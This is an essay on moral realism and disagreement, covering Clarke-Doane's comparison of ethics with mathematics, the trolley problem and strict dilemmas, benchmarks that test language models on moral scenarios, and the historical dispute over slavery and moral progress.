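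Clarke-Doane thinks that moral realists may have an easier time with this challenge, because moral claims are about people and actions, which we can observe, while claims about numbers are about things that have no effects. Wrongness itself may not cause anything, but arguably neither does being a restaurant, and nobody doubts that people can recognise restaurants. The comparison has an obvious weakness. Anyone who knows that a business serves meals at tables to paying customers knows that it is a restaurant, but two people can know every fact about the promise and the broken leg and still disagree about what you should do. Clarke-Doane replies that philosophers can intelligibly deny that restaurants exist and claim that there are only particles arranged in certain ways. That doubt seems much more remote than the disagreement about the promise.

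David Enoch has used mathematics to defend moral realism against the problem of disagreement. When two people disagree about a sum, we assume that at least one has made a mistake, and we don't stop believing in arithmetic. He thinks moral realists can assume the same about moral disagreements. But each time we find the mistake in a sum, as the referee did with the forgotten 1, we gain support for the assumption, and we rarely settle disagreements about promises that way.

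Jonas objects that mathematical realists can explain disagreement in a way that moral realists cannot. They can accept Hamkins's many universes and hold that people who disagree about the continuum hypothesis are studying different parts of mathematical reality. She imagines Peter and Mary arguing about whether to execute people who murder for pleasure. A moral realist cannot say that each is describing a separate moral universe, because both are talking about what to do in this one. Her argument requires only that a mathematical realist could coherently believe in the many universes, not that they exist.

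By 2020 Clarke-Doane had accepted something similar. In *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024), he explains that he thinks mathematical questions are mostly like the question of Euclid's parallel postulate. If two straight lines cross a third and lean towards each other, they must eventually meet in Euclid's geometry, but in some other geometries they need not. A mathematician can study both kinds of geometry without deciding which is right. You cannot treat the promise like this, because you cannot spend the night at both the bedside and the hospital.

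Clarke-Doane concludes that practical questions are more objective than mathematical ones, because they require a single answer, but that facts cannot settle them. Suppose you discover that you ought to help the stranger. Suppose another society guides and criticises conduct with a slightly different notion, "ought-star", and that you ought-star to keep your promise instead. You would still have to decide whether to do what you ought or what you ought-star. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), he repeats that knowing what we ought to do would not settle what to do, even if there were moral facts and we knew many of them.

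His critics dispute this step. Berry, in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, suggests that someone who sincerely accepts that she ought to help already intends to help, unless she is weak-willed or conflicted, and that if the foreign notion makes her hesitate, she is reconsidering what she ought to do. Sarah McGrath replies that some facts clearly do settle questions, since facts about what will happen settle what to expect. Eklund, in *The Normative Pluriverse* (2020), argues that the idea of such rival notions has serious problems that Clarke-Doane does not explore enough. If Clarke-Doane is right, even a perfect moral answer key would leave a person to decide whether to follow it. That would limit the key's usefulness without making any of its answers incorrect.

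### Sums that rival theories share

Set theorists who disagree about the continuum hypothesis agree that 34957 plus 70764 is 105721. The two rules for addition hold in every universe that satisfies the usual axioms, and any sum follows from them in a finite number of steps. Someone who distrusts axioms altogether can check the sum by counting out two heaps of pebbles, combining them and counting the total.

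Even the most radical doubts about mathematics do not affect such sums. Hamkins questions whether "and so on" in "1, 2, 3 and so on" picks out a single infinite series, but he does not dispute particular sums. A few mathematicians doubt that 2 to the power of 100 is a genuine number, but it has 31 digits, far more than any number in Turing's sum, so their doubt does not affect that sum. Field denies that numbers exist, which makes "2 + 2 = 4" untrue if taken literally. He can still agree that anyone who has two apples and picks two more has four, because that is a claim about apples.

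Clarke-Doane makes an exception for arithmetic when he compares mathematics with geometry. He points out that a theory's consistency depends on facts about arithmetic. A computer could derive one consequence of the axioms after another, looking for a proof that 0 = 1. If there is no fact about whether it would ever find one, there is no fact about whether the axioms are consistent. Gödel's and Cohen's proofs assume that the axioms are consistent, so someone who treated arithmetic as one option among many could not say definitely what they established.

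His comparison therefore works best between disputed axioms and moral first principles. A consequentialist and a deontologist may be no worse off than two set theorists who disagree about large cardinals. The comparison does not extend to sums and moral verdicts, because the set theorists' disagreement does not affect their arithmetic, while people who disagree about promises may give opposite answers about what to do in a particular case.

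### Is there an undisputed core in ethics?

Clarke-Doane replies to this as well. He knows of nobody who rejects 1 + 1 = 2, apart from those who reject all mathematical claims. Even Nelson could accept it. Clarke-Doane also knows of nobody who denies that burning babies for fun is wrong, apart from those who reject all moral claims. His other moral example is that some people are sometimes permitted to stand up. He concludes that both subjects have an undisputed core, and that we can learn little from either core about the rest of its subject.

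This seems right about single statements, but people who agree on sums also share a procedure for settling new ones. Agreed moral claims don't settle new cases in the same way. Knowing that it is wrong to burn babies for fun does not help you decide about the promise, since neither staying nor leaving is cruel or done for fun. Ethics also has no evidence to offer a nihilist that is as independent as a heap of pebbles.

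Researchers could still use moral claims that hardly anyone disputes as an answer key to detect a machine with appalling views. The key would be much less useful for showing that a machine judges better than people do, because almost everyone would get full marks. An arithmetic test can separate good performers from bad ones because people who agree on how to add still make mistakes when they do it.

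## The trolley problem and what lack of agreement shows

Researchers who want harder moral questions than the ones everyone agrees on have often taken them from the trolley problem, a set of imaginary cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen who cannot get off the track. You can use a switch to turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. In the footbridge case, the trolley is again heading for five workmen, but there is no side track. You are on a bridge over the track next to a very heavy man, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him in front of it.

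In both cases one person dies if you act and five die if you don't. Most people say they would turn the trolley but would not push the man, as LaCroix and Luccioni note.

### What Foot and Thomson used the cases for

The British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, introduced the example of a runaway tram to help her think about abortion. The driver can only choose between a track with five men on it and a track with one. She compared him with a judge who can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot asked why we should say "without hesitation" that the driver should steer towards the one man, when most of us would be appalled by what the judge did.

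Catholic moralists had an explanation, the doctrine of double effect. Under it, people may sometimes cause a harm they foresee, even when they may not aim at that harm as a goal or a means. The driver foresees a death but doesn't need it, and would be glad if the man survived by clinging to the tunnel wall, whereas the judge needs his man to die. Foot once found this convincing but came to reject it because of cases like that of a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas. The fumes will kill a sixth patient, who can't be moved. His death would be an unwanted side effect, yet making the gas seems wrong.

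Foot proposed instead that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge would injure one man to help five others.

Judith Jarvis Thomson named the trolley problem in 1976 (quoted in Stephen Butterfill's lecture slides, *Thomson's Other Method of Trolley Cases*). The footbridge case comes from the same article, according to Jacobin's *Judith Jarvis Thomson (1929–2020)* (2020). Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) then replaced the driver with a bystander at the switch. A driver who fails to turn the trolley kills five people, but a bystander who does nothing only lets them die. If killing one person is worse than letting five die, the bystander must leave the switch alone. Thomson thought the bystander may turn the trolley, so she needed another explanation of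 why a surgeon may not kill a healthy young man for organs to save five patients.

Thomson suggested that people may redirect an existing threat from a larger group to a smaller one, as long as the means they use do not infringe anyone's rights. The bystander only moves a trolley. Pushing a man off a bridge infringes his rights even if the trolley misses him. The surgeon doesn't redirect anything, because his patients are dying of organ failure and the young man would die of the operation. She admitted that it was not clear to her why morality should make an exception for redirecting threats.

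### The verdicts that different theories give

A consequentialist who looks only at the number of deaths would both turn the trolley and push the man, since one death is better than five. Many deontologists would refuse to push him. Followers of Immanuel Kant, for example, object that you would be using him merely as a means. The bystander doesn't use the workman this way, because the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty.

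Deontologists also disagree among themselves. The table shows whether each principle, in its simplest form, allows you to save the five if the one will die as a result.

| Principle | Tram driver | Bystander at the switch | Footbridge | Surgeon | Hospital gas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Double effect | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Not injuring is stricter than helping (Foot) | Yes | No | No | No | No |
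| Redirecting a threat (Thomson in 1985) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Thomson's principle gives the verdicts she started with, but she chose it partly for that reason, so it is not independent evidence that they are correct. New cases can also count against it. Selim Berker's teaching handout *The Trolley Problem* (2007) includes one by the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which the five are sitting on a giant turntable. You can rotate it to move them out of the trolley's path, but it will crush a bystander. Some philosophers think you may do this, although you would be creating a new threat to the bystander rather than redirecting the trolley.

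Some of the verdicts Foot took for granted drew immediate objections. She had written that a doctor with a scarce drug should give it to five patients who each need a fifth of the supply rather than to one who needs it all. In a reply printed directly after Foot's article, Elizabeth Anscombe saw nothing wrong with treating the one patient. She argued that none of the five could complain that the doctor owed him the drug, so the doctor would not have wronged any of them. She also asked how anyone could resolve the disagreement.

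### Thomson changes her answer

In "Turning the Trolley" (2008), Thomson decided that she had been wrong about the bystander. She imagined giving him a third option, turning the trolley onto himself. She argued that morality does not require him to die for the five, but that if he is unwilling to die, he may not make the workman die instead. The philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians repeats her comparison with someone who wants to give money to Oxfam but steals it from another person because he doesn't feel like using his own.

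Thomson then removed the third option. *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (Shaver, 2011) divides the rest of her argument into two parts. If the bystander would have refused to sacrifice himself, he cannot decently make the workman do it. Even if he would have been willing, he would be killing a man who had not consented, when he could permissibly do nothing. On her argument, he may not turn the trolley in either case. The switch and the footbridge then no longer differ, and a summary from Oxford University Press describes the trolley problem as a "nonproblem" on this view. Thomson still thought that a driver must turn, because otherwise he would kill five people.

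Shaver rejects both parts. Suppose you could save five people by blackening a stranger's toenail, but you would not have put up with a black toenail yourself. Your unwillingness would be discreditable, but you still ought to save them, because your character and the rightness of your act are separate questions. As for the willing bystander, the workman's lack of consent is a reason not to turn the trolley, but most people think the five deaths matter more. In *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, Peter Graham also thinks Thomson's later view is mistaken.

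Thomson changed her verdict because she had thought of a new case and decided that the old verdict did not fit with what she believed about it, not because she had learnt new facts about trolleys. This is a respectable way to change one's mind, and it shows that an expert can revise a verdict for reasons. But her argument failed to convince Shaver and Graham, whereas everyone who can add changes the answer in the same direction when the referee points out a forgotten 1 in a sum. Someone who had copied her 1985 verdict into an answer key could not have decided in 2008 whether to correct it just by noting that she had changed her mind.

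### Explanations of the disagreement

There are at least four possible explanations of why people do not agree on a moral question:

1. It has an answer that people have not found or cannot prove.
2. It has no determinate answer.
3. Neither option is better than the other, and they are not equally good.
4. Every option is wrong.

Ignorance is the simplest explanation for lack of agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who depended on him. He might have been unsure because he could not tell whether he would make any difference to the war. People can also be unsure which principle applies, or how much weight to give it. Not knowing which of two obligations is stronger does not show that neither is.

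A question has no determinate answer if the facts and the meanings of its words do not settle it. For instance, no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, and "permissible" may be vague in a similar way. Foot remarked that what we would be prepared to do when a great many people were involved was another matter. If you may not push a man off a bridge to save five people but may do so to save a million, there is probably no exact number at which pushing him becomes permissible. But the question would lack a determinate answer only for numbers in between, just as some men are definitely bald and others definitely are not.

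According to *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, Thomas Nagel argued that some conflicts cannot be resolved because the values involved come from different sources that people cannot always compare. The number of lives saved and the workman's right not to be killed might be values of this kind. Ruth Chang holds that options which seem incomparable may instead be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Suppose you are torn between turning the trolley and leaving it, then learn that turning it would also save the five men's tools. If the two options had been exactly equal, the tools would have made turning it the better choice. You are probably still torn, so the options do not seem to have been equal. This test doesn't rule out ignorance, however, because someone who did not know which option was much better would also remain torn.

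The remaining possibility is a strict moral dilemma, in which you do wrong whatever you do. Philosophers often use "moral dilemma" more loosely, for any case in which strong moral reasons support incompatible acts. Bernard Williams and Ruth Barcan Marcus both argued that strict dilemmas exist.

### The logic of strict dilemmas

Strict dilemmas conflict with two principles that many philosophers accept. The promise to the dying friend shows how. Suppose that neither obligation gives way to the other:

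1. You ought to keep your promise.
2. You ought to help the stranger.
3. You cannot do both.
4. If you ought to do something, you can do it.
5. If you ought to do one thing and you ought to do another, you ought to do both.
6. So you ought to keep your promise and help the stranger (from 1, 2 and 5).
7. So you can keep your promise and help the stranger (from 4 and 6).

Line 7 contradicts line 3. Lines 1 to 3 describe the dilemma and do not contradict each other. The contradiction arises only when we add line 4, which philosophers shorten to "ought implies can", and line 5, the agglomeration principle.

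Opponents of strict dilemmas, such as Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman, keep the two principles and conclude that lines 1 and 2 cannot both be true. In their view, either one obligation overrides the other or your only duty is to do one of the two things. E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg believed in strict dilemmas and gave up line 4, while Williams and Bas van Fraassen gave up line 5.

Each side needs a reason that does not assume its own view of dilemmas. One objection to line 4 is that a tenant who has spent his rent money on a holiday still ought to pay the rent. A defender of line 4 would answer that he ought not to have spent it, and now ought to pay as soon as he can. Williams pointed out that other practical judgments do not combine as line 5 requires. For example, it may be sensible to take one brand of sleeping pill and sensible to take another, but not sensible to take both. However,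 "sensible" is weaker than "ought", so this does not show that obligations fail to combine.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out another argument that uses neither principle. If you ought to help the stranger, and helping her means leaving your friend, it seems you ought to leave your friend. But you also ought to stay with him, so staying is both required and forbidden. Defenders of dilemmas usually avoid this conclusion by denying that you ought to do everything that meeting an obligation requires. They have some independent reason to deny it. You ought to help an injured man, and you can help him only if he is injured, but it does not follow that he ought to be injured.

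Williams and Marcus also appealed to guilt. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard tells Sophie she must choose which of her two children will be killed, and both will die if she refuses. She will feel terrible guilt whichever child she saves, and we might think there was something wrong with her if she did not. If guilt is appropriate only for people who have done wrong, she does wrong either way.

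Opponents reply that Sophie ought to feel regret, which can be just as painful as guilt. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will bitterly regret the pain she causes, but she has done nothing wrong. Insisting that Sophie should feel guilt rather than regret assumes that she has done wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. They can say that she fulfilled her duty, which was to save one child or the other.

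Thomson used a similar idea in 1985 to explain why some people feel uneasy about turning the trolley. She thought the bystander would wrong the workman by killing him, even though turning the trolley was permissible. On that view, the switch case is not a strict dilemma, and the unease is not evidence that the bystander acts wrongly.

### LaCroix's objection to scoring machines on dilemmas

Researchers in machine ethics have long used such cases to test their systems. Vivek Nallur's survey, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), lists the trolley problem among the usual dilemmas and calls dilemmas a "neutral" and "objective" way to test an ethical machine. Nallur accepts that a handful of dilemmas may cover too few kinds of decision, and suggests adding more. This would broaden the test, but someone would still have to say which answers are correct.

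LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that such tests misuse philosophical thought experiments and that the consequences could be catastrophic. Philosophers use dilemmas to isolate the morally important features of a case and to reveal conflicts between theories and intuitions. Foot could discuss the principles behind abortion more easily by writing about trams, because her readers were less likely to have fixed opinions about them. LaCroix and Luccioni summarise his conclusion by writing that dilemmas "have no right answer, by design", so scoring a machine on them is a category mistake. A category mistake treats something as a kind of thing it is not. For example, a tourist makes one by seeing all the colleges at Oxford and then asking where the university is.

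Foot and Thomson thought the verdicts in the original cases of the tram driver and the surgeon were clear, and they wanted to know what explained the difference. They did not choose the cases because people disagreed about them. Foot also defended the objectivity of morality throughout her career, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot*, so she is unlikely to have thought she was designing questions without answers.

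Other cases are included in a test because people disagree about them, but even these may have correct answers. Whether the question "May the bystander turn the trolley?" has one depends on why people disagree. If they are merely ignorant, the answer is yes or no, and they have not established which. If the options are on a par, the answer is presumably yes, because he may do either. If the case is a strict dilemma, the answer is no, though leaving the switch alone is also wrong. The question lacks a correct answer only if the matter is indeterminate. LaCroix's slogan conflates the claim that no act is right with the claim that no answer is right.

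The wording of a test can also make people seem to disagree when they don't. Thomson reported that everyone she asked about the driver said he was permitted to turn the trolley, while only some said he was required to. If a test asks "Should he turn it?" and allows only yes or no, two people who both think he may turn it but doesn't have to could give different answers.

A collection of disputed cases is also a biased sample of moral questions. An examiner who set only problems like the continuum hypothesis would find that candidates disagreed about nearly everything, but would not learn whether they agreed about sums. Trolley cases cannot show how often people disagree about moral questions in general, because they leave out questions that are rarely disputed, such as whether a nurse may steal from her patients.

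These replies don't answer LaCroix's practical objection. Even if the switch case has a correct answer, a researcher who marks "turn the trolley" as correct is siding with Thomson's 1985 view against her 2008 view. A machine's score would then show whether it agreed with the researcher. LaCroix allows that dilemmas have appropriate uses in machine ethics, and researchers can learn something about a machine by finding out which considerations change its answer.

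### Easy and hard cases in the MoralChoice survey

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes MoralChoice, a survey of language models with 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, in which one of two actions is clearly preferable, and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, in which neither is. (The paper also gives a total of 1,767 scenarios, but the two figures add up to 1,367.) In one low-ambiguity scenario, a driver approaching a pedestrian can slow down or accelerate and hit him. In one high-ambiguity scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die.

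The researchers put each scenario to 28 models in six forms, using three different wordings and listing the two actions in both orders. They collected several replies to each form and sorted them by the action they favoured. They estimated a model's action likelihood, the probability that it chooses a given action, from the share of its replies that favoured that action. They averaged this over the six forms so that the result would not depend on a single wording.

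They measured a model's uncertainty by its entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each action. With two actions and logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 if the model always chooses the same action and 1 if it chooses each half the time. High entropy over the six forms doesn't always mean that a model is uncertain on each form. A model that always picks whichever action comes first chooses each action half the time over the six forms, so its entropy is 1, although its choice on any single form is certain. The researchers therefore also measured how consistent each model was from one form to another and how uncertain it was within each form.

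Most models chose the commonsense action in the easy scenarios and were uncertain in the hard ones. Some were uncertain even in easy scenarios, sometimes because their answers changed with the wording. A few clearly favored one action in the hard scenarios, and the answers from OpenAI's GPT-4, two of Anthropic's Claude models and a Google model agreed especially closely.

The inconsistency is a fault whatever the right answers are, because listing two actions in a different order doesn't change which is better. Few people would dispute the right answers in the easy scenarios, so the researchers could also use them to identify some weak models. The clear preferences in the hard scenarios are more difficult to assess, because they might reflect something that most people miss or only repeat opinions from the models' training. The close agreement among the companies' models doesn't show which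 is true, since the models may have been trained on similar material and similar human feedback.

All 28 models are now several generations old, but researchers still use the same kinds of cases. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark for language models, has 90 scenarios. Fifteen are trolley problems, including versions of the switch and the footbridge, and others involve medical cases, crowded lifeboats and choices between people and robots. *CORDA* aims partly to test whether models apply moral rules consistently when a dilemma keeps its structure but changes its setting. Researchers can check this without knowing which rule is correct, because a model that always sacrificed one person to save five would be as consistent as one that never did.

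## Slavery, a moral question once disputed and now widely agreed

People once disagreed about slavery, as they still do about whether a bystander may turn the trolley. Almost nobody defends slavery now, and no country's laws allow one person to own another, although some people still hold others in slavery illegally. Abolition is the favourite example of philosophers who write about moral progress, according to Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices*. Its history is a test of two common inferences: that disagreement about a moral question means it has no correct answer, and that agreement means people have found the correct answer.

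### The dispute over slavery

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle argued in his *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature. He thought they could follow others' reasoning but could not direct their own lives, so having a master was good for them. *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer, 2016) quotes Aristotle's description of the just way of acquiring slaves as a kind of hunting or war. But Aristotle admitted that war could enslave people who were not slaves by nature. He also reported that some thinkers considered slavery unjust because it rested on force.

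In the fourth century AD, the bishop Gregory of Nyssa asked what price could buy a person made in God's image. In 1688 a group of Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, asked other Christians whether they would be willing to be slaves themselves. Later abolitionists argued that all people had the same natural rights and collected evidence of how many captives died on slave ships. Their opponents replied that slaves were property, that plantations could not survive without them and that the Bible permitted slavery. Huemer notes that Exodus exempts a master from punishment if the slave he has beaten gets up after a day or two. In 1837 John C. Calhoun told the United States Senate that slavery was a positive good.

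Ottobah Cugoano, whom slave traders had kidnapped as a boy in what is now Ghana, published a book against slavery in London in 1787. He argued that a man who buys another without his consent robs him every day, and that the victim has a duty to escape. In 1791 enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rebelled and won their freedom, and the colony became independent as Haiti in 1804. But most enslaved people left no record of their opinions. Few could write, and several American states made it a crime to teach them.

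A count of recorded opinions therefore leaves out most of the people whom slavery harmed. The 1860 federal census found about 704,000 people in South Carolina, about 402,000 of them enslaved. A poll of the state's voters, all of them white men, would almost certainly have found a majority in favour of slavery. If every adult had been polled and had felt free to answer honestly, a majority might well have opposed it. Runaways and rebels clearly objected to their own enslavement, though a person can hate being a slave without objecting to slavery in general.

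A poll of everyone would have recorded opinion more accurately, but it would not have reliably shown what was right. About 31 per cent of Virginia's population lived in slavery, so a poll of all adults there could still have favoured slavery. Few people today would conclude from such polls that slavery was wrong in South Carolina and right in Virginia.

### Mackie's argument from relativity

J. L. Mackie, an error theorist, used the variety of moral opinion to argue against objective values in 1977. His argument runs roughly as follows:

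1. Moral codes differ between societies, between periods, and between groups within a society.
2. These differences might arise because people perceive objective values, but most of them perceive them very badly.
3. They might instead arise because people's codes reflect the ways they live.
4. Ways of life explain the differences better than bad perception does.
5. So we have a reason to doubt that there are objective values.

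Mackie used the example of monogamy. He thought that people approve of it because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. Someone could similarly argue that planters approved of slavery because they had grown up on plantations and lived off them. Mackie knew that scientists also disagree, but he thought this was because they draw uncertain conclusions from inadequate evidence. He did not think this explained moral disagreements.

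Line 5 does not follow from line 4. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explaining moral opinions by ways of life leaves open whether moral facts exist. Planters could have approved of slavery because they lived off it, whether or not it was wrong. The explanation implies only that we can account for their opinion without mentioning moral facts, which brings Mackie's argument close to Harman's challenge.

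An argument against the existence of moral facts needs a premise about how people could discover them. David Wiggins stated a suitable one in 1987, that if something is true, people will come to agree on it in favourable circumstances. Realists who accept this premise have to explain why people disagreed about slavery for so long. Realists could instead reject it and say that people cannot discover moral facts, but few want to defend facts that nobody could use.

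### How realists explain the disagreement

Most realists answer that the circumstances were unfavourable. Philosophers call a moral disagreement radical if it would persist even among people in the best position for inquiry that humans could hope to reach. Realists argue that only radical disagreements threaten their view and that most actual disagreements are not radical.

The dispute about slavery was partly about facts. Aristotle's defence depended on a false claim about what some people's minds are like. Self-interest also played a part, since planters had a great deal to lose from abolition. Thomas Nagel suggested that self-interest may explain why people disagree more about ethics than about other subjects. David Brink added that people often fail to think their moral beliefs through. Derek Parfit thought it was too early to give up hope of moral agreement, because people had practised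 secular moral reasoning for only a short time.

In 1986, Peter Railton identified what is morally right with, roughly, what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally. He argued that a society that ignores some people's interests gives them a reason to resist, so it risks unrest until it takes account of them. The revolt in Saint-Domingue fits this account well. But other slaveholding societies lasted for centuries by crushing revolts, so the pressure Railton describes can be too weak to change anything.

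These explanations cover much of the dispute, but perhaps not all of it. Enslaved people also had an interest in the answer, so a realist needs a reason to think that self-interest misled only the planters. One plausible reason is that enslaved people knew from experience what slavery was like, while planters had a motive not to find out. A harder problem is that dismissing a planter's opinion because he favoured himself assumes that moral judgments should be impartial. A planter who openly held that his own people mattered more could reject that assumption without getting any facts wrong.

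The philosophers John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich looked for a clear example of radical moral disagreement and cited work by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett. Cohen and Nisbett studied why some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North, and attributed the difference to a Southern culture of honour, which permits harsh responses even to minor insults. Many Southern settlers were descended from herders, who were less likely to lose cattle to thieves if they had a reputation for violence. Neither Northerners nor Southerners seem to be ignorant of any relevant fact.

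A realist can reply, following Brink, that they may not have reflected enough. A Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry revised in March 2026 suggests that it may be too early to estimate confidently how much moral disagreement is radical, because philosophers have not settled what counts as a shortcoming. For example, some think emotions distort moral judgment, while others think emotions can improve it.

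David Enoch's point about disagreements over sums applies to science too. Huemer mentions an ancient Egyptian account in which the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, but the Earth had an age whatever people believed about it. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from disagreement alone that slavery was neither right nor wrong. Mackie's argument is harder to answer this way, because he claimed moral disagreements have a different kind of cause.

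### Whether an early critic could have known

Even if a disputed moral question has a correct answer, disagreement might prevent people from knowing it. Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that you do not know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are wrong than that you are. She concluded that many people's beliefs about disputed questions such as capital punishment and eating meat are not knowledge.

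The belief that slavery is wrong survives this test today because McGrath treats holding an opinion far from everyone else's as a reason not to trust a person's judgment. In Aristotle's time, the same rule would have counted against slavery's critics. They could have replied that slave owners had an interest in the matter, but even with arguments as good as ours, they would have found McGrath's standard harder to meet than we do.

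Huemer concedes that most people who condemn slavery now would have accepted it if they had grown up in the American South two hundred years ago, because people take most of their moral beliefs from their societies. He compares this to his knowledge that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. He knows it only because he trusts his society's experts, and trusting experts would have misled him in most earlier societies. He argues that what matters is whether the society reached its belief by a reliable process.

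This answers the worry if societies have a reliable process for reaching moral beliefs. Huemer thinks reformers are on average less biased than their opponents and gradually persuade them. Geologists can check a date by measuring the decay of several elements in the same rocks, but Huemer has no comparable way to check that the beliefs reformers spread are true.

### What fully rational people would agree on

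Some realists identify the correct answer with what people would agree on under ideal conditions. In 1994 Michael Smith proposed, roughly, that an act is right if all fully rational people would want people to do it in the circumstances. Fully rational people have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and they have deliberated until their desires form a coherent whole. Nobody meets this standard, so we can't find out directly what such people would want by asking them. On Smith's view, South Carolina's voters could all have been wrong about slavery. He also accepted that if fully rational people would not agree, there would be no moral facts.

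Smith had some evidence that they would agree. Past disputes about slavery, workers' rights and women's rights had seemed just as hard to resolve as present ones, and he thought moral argument had helped to end them. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, replies that people can change their minds during an argument without being persuaded by good reasons, for instance because they admire a speaker or are afraid to disagree with the majority. One of his examples is an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who showed people a still spot of light that appeared to move in a dark room. People saw very different movements at first, but their reports became more alike when they had to describe the light in front of one another.

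Smith's proposal also depends on what he counts as fully rational. If rationality includes giving weight to everyone's interests, a planter who ignores the interests of the people he enslaves is irrational by definition, but the planter can reject that definition. If rationality requires only true beliefs, good reasoning and coherent desires, a planter might have all of these and still want to keep slaves. Smith expected reflection to change such a person's desires. He may have been right, but the change in ordinary people's opinions over two centuries is weak evidence about people who know everything relevant and never reason badly.

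### Whether abolition supports realism

Huemer argues that the spread of abolition is evidence for moral realism because it is part of a much wider trend. The European murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, but about half were by the time he wrote. Governments also ended torture, let women vote and gave up their colonies. Huemer calls this trend liberalisation, a growing belief that people are moral equals who deserve respect and that gratuitous violence is wrong. He thinks it would be a strange coincidence if so many separate causes had pushed so many countries in the same direction.

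In his view, reformers see slightly further than their contemporaries and persuade some of them, and the next generation starts from there. John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but could not bring himself to tolerate atheists, whom later reformers included. Huemer explains abolition in the following steps:

1. People's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time.
2. Slavery is seriously unjust.
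3. So people were likely to come to believe that it is seriously unjust.
4. People tend to abolish practices they believe to be seriously unjust.
5. So people were likely to abolish slavery.

An anti-realist will not grant lines 1 and 2. Huemer offers them as part of the best explanation of history, so they need to explain it better than the alternatives do. Nigel Pleasants argued in 2010 that abolitionists succeeded only once wage labour had given employers a workable alternative to slavery. His account helps explain the timing of abolition, since people had been arguing against slavery for more than two thousand years, but it is unlikely to be the full explanation. The historian Seymour Drescher argued that British slavery was still profitable when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807.

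The coincidence is also less surprising than Huemer suggests. Many campaigners for women's votes in the United States had worked against slavery and reused the same arguments about rights. Governments copied and pressured one another, and they negotiated with one another, as they did over the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. The Overcoming Bias post *Testing Moral Progress* argues that growing wealth explains the changes in values better than moral learning does. Huemer objects that the rich were often the oppressors in earlier societies, but according to the post, wealth can affect whole societies differently from individuals. For example, rich societies have fewer children, even where rich and poor people within a society have about the same number.

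Huemer says that anti-realists cannot treat disagreement as evidence against realism and then refuse to treat agreement as evidence for it. Hassan denies that the two cases are symmetrical. Huemer is right that if continued disagreement would have made realism less likely, agreement must make it more likely, but the amounts can be very different. Suppose lasting agreement about slavery had a 90 per cent chance if realism is true, and an 80 per cent chance if it is false, because wage labour and diplomacy might have produced it anyway. Someone who started with even odds should move only to 9 to 8 in favour of realism after seeing agreement, but would have had to move to 2 to 1 against it after seeing continued disagreement. The figures are invented, but they show why the strength of Huemer's argument depends on how well other explanations account for the agreement.

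### Calling abolition progress without realism

Anti-realists can also regard abolition as progress. Simon Blackburn, a quasi-realist, holds that to call a change in attitudes an improvement is to endorse it, using values we have now. He can still say that slavery was wrong even in societies that approved of it, because we object to what it does to people, whatever their masters think. He also allows that some of our attitudes may need improving, for instance through better information or wider sympathy.

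If the defenders of slavery had won, their descendants might have called the defeat of abolitionism progress. Blackburn, like a realist, can say that they would have been wrong. But on his view, it is no surprise that history seems to have moved towards our values, because we judge it by those values. This apparent progress is therefore not independent evidence that our values are correct.

Relativists have more trouble with the case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* reports critics' objection that relativism implies slavery is morally right by the norms of a slave society. A relativist can answer that South Carolina had no single set of norms, since enslaved people did not share those of the planters. But the planters would still have acted rightly by their own standards.

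Philosophers still debate how to recognise moral progress when the standards for judging it also change, a question raised at the Royal Institute of Philosophy's *Has there been moral progress?* (2025). Rahel Jaeggi recommends looking at the process rather than a list of good results. She thinks moral progress is a kind of learning from experience that blocks certain forms of regression. Hanno Sauer replies in *Trust the Process* (2025) that calling particular social changes progress is not inherently objectionable. He explained such changes by cultural evolution in an earlier book, *Moral Teleology*, and argued that realism cannot account for them.

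Sauer's approach seems reasonable for people who are surer that abolition was progress than of any theory of progress, but it would not help them persuade someone who thinks abolition was a mistake. There may also be more than one kind of progress. Peter Singer described moral thought as moving from concern for one's own group towards concern for everyone, and abolition fits that description easily. Ruiz (2026), in *Beyond the Expanding Circle*, proposes a more pluralist account.

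### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Evolution gives another reason to doubt that moral beliefs track independent facts. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value, since ancestors who cared for their children and returned favours tended to leave more descendants. Realists therefore have to explain how this influence relates to moral truths that do not depend on anyone's attitudes.

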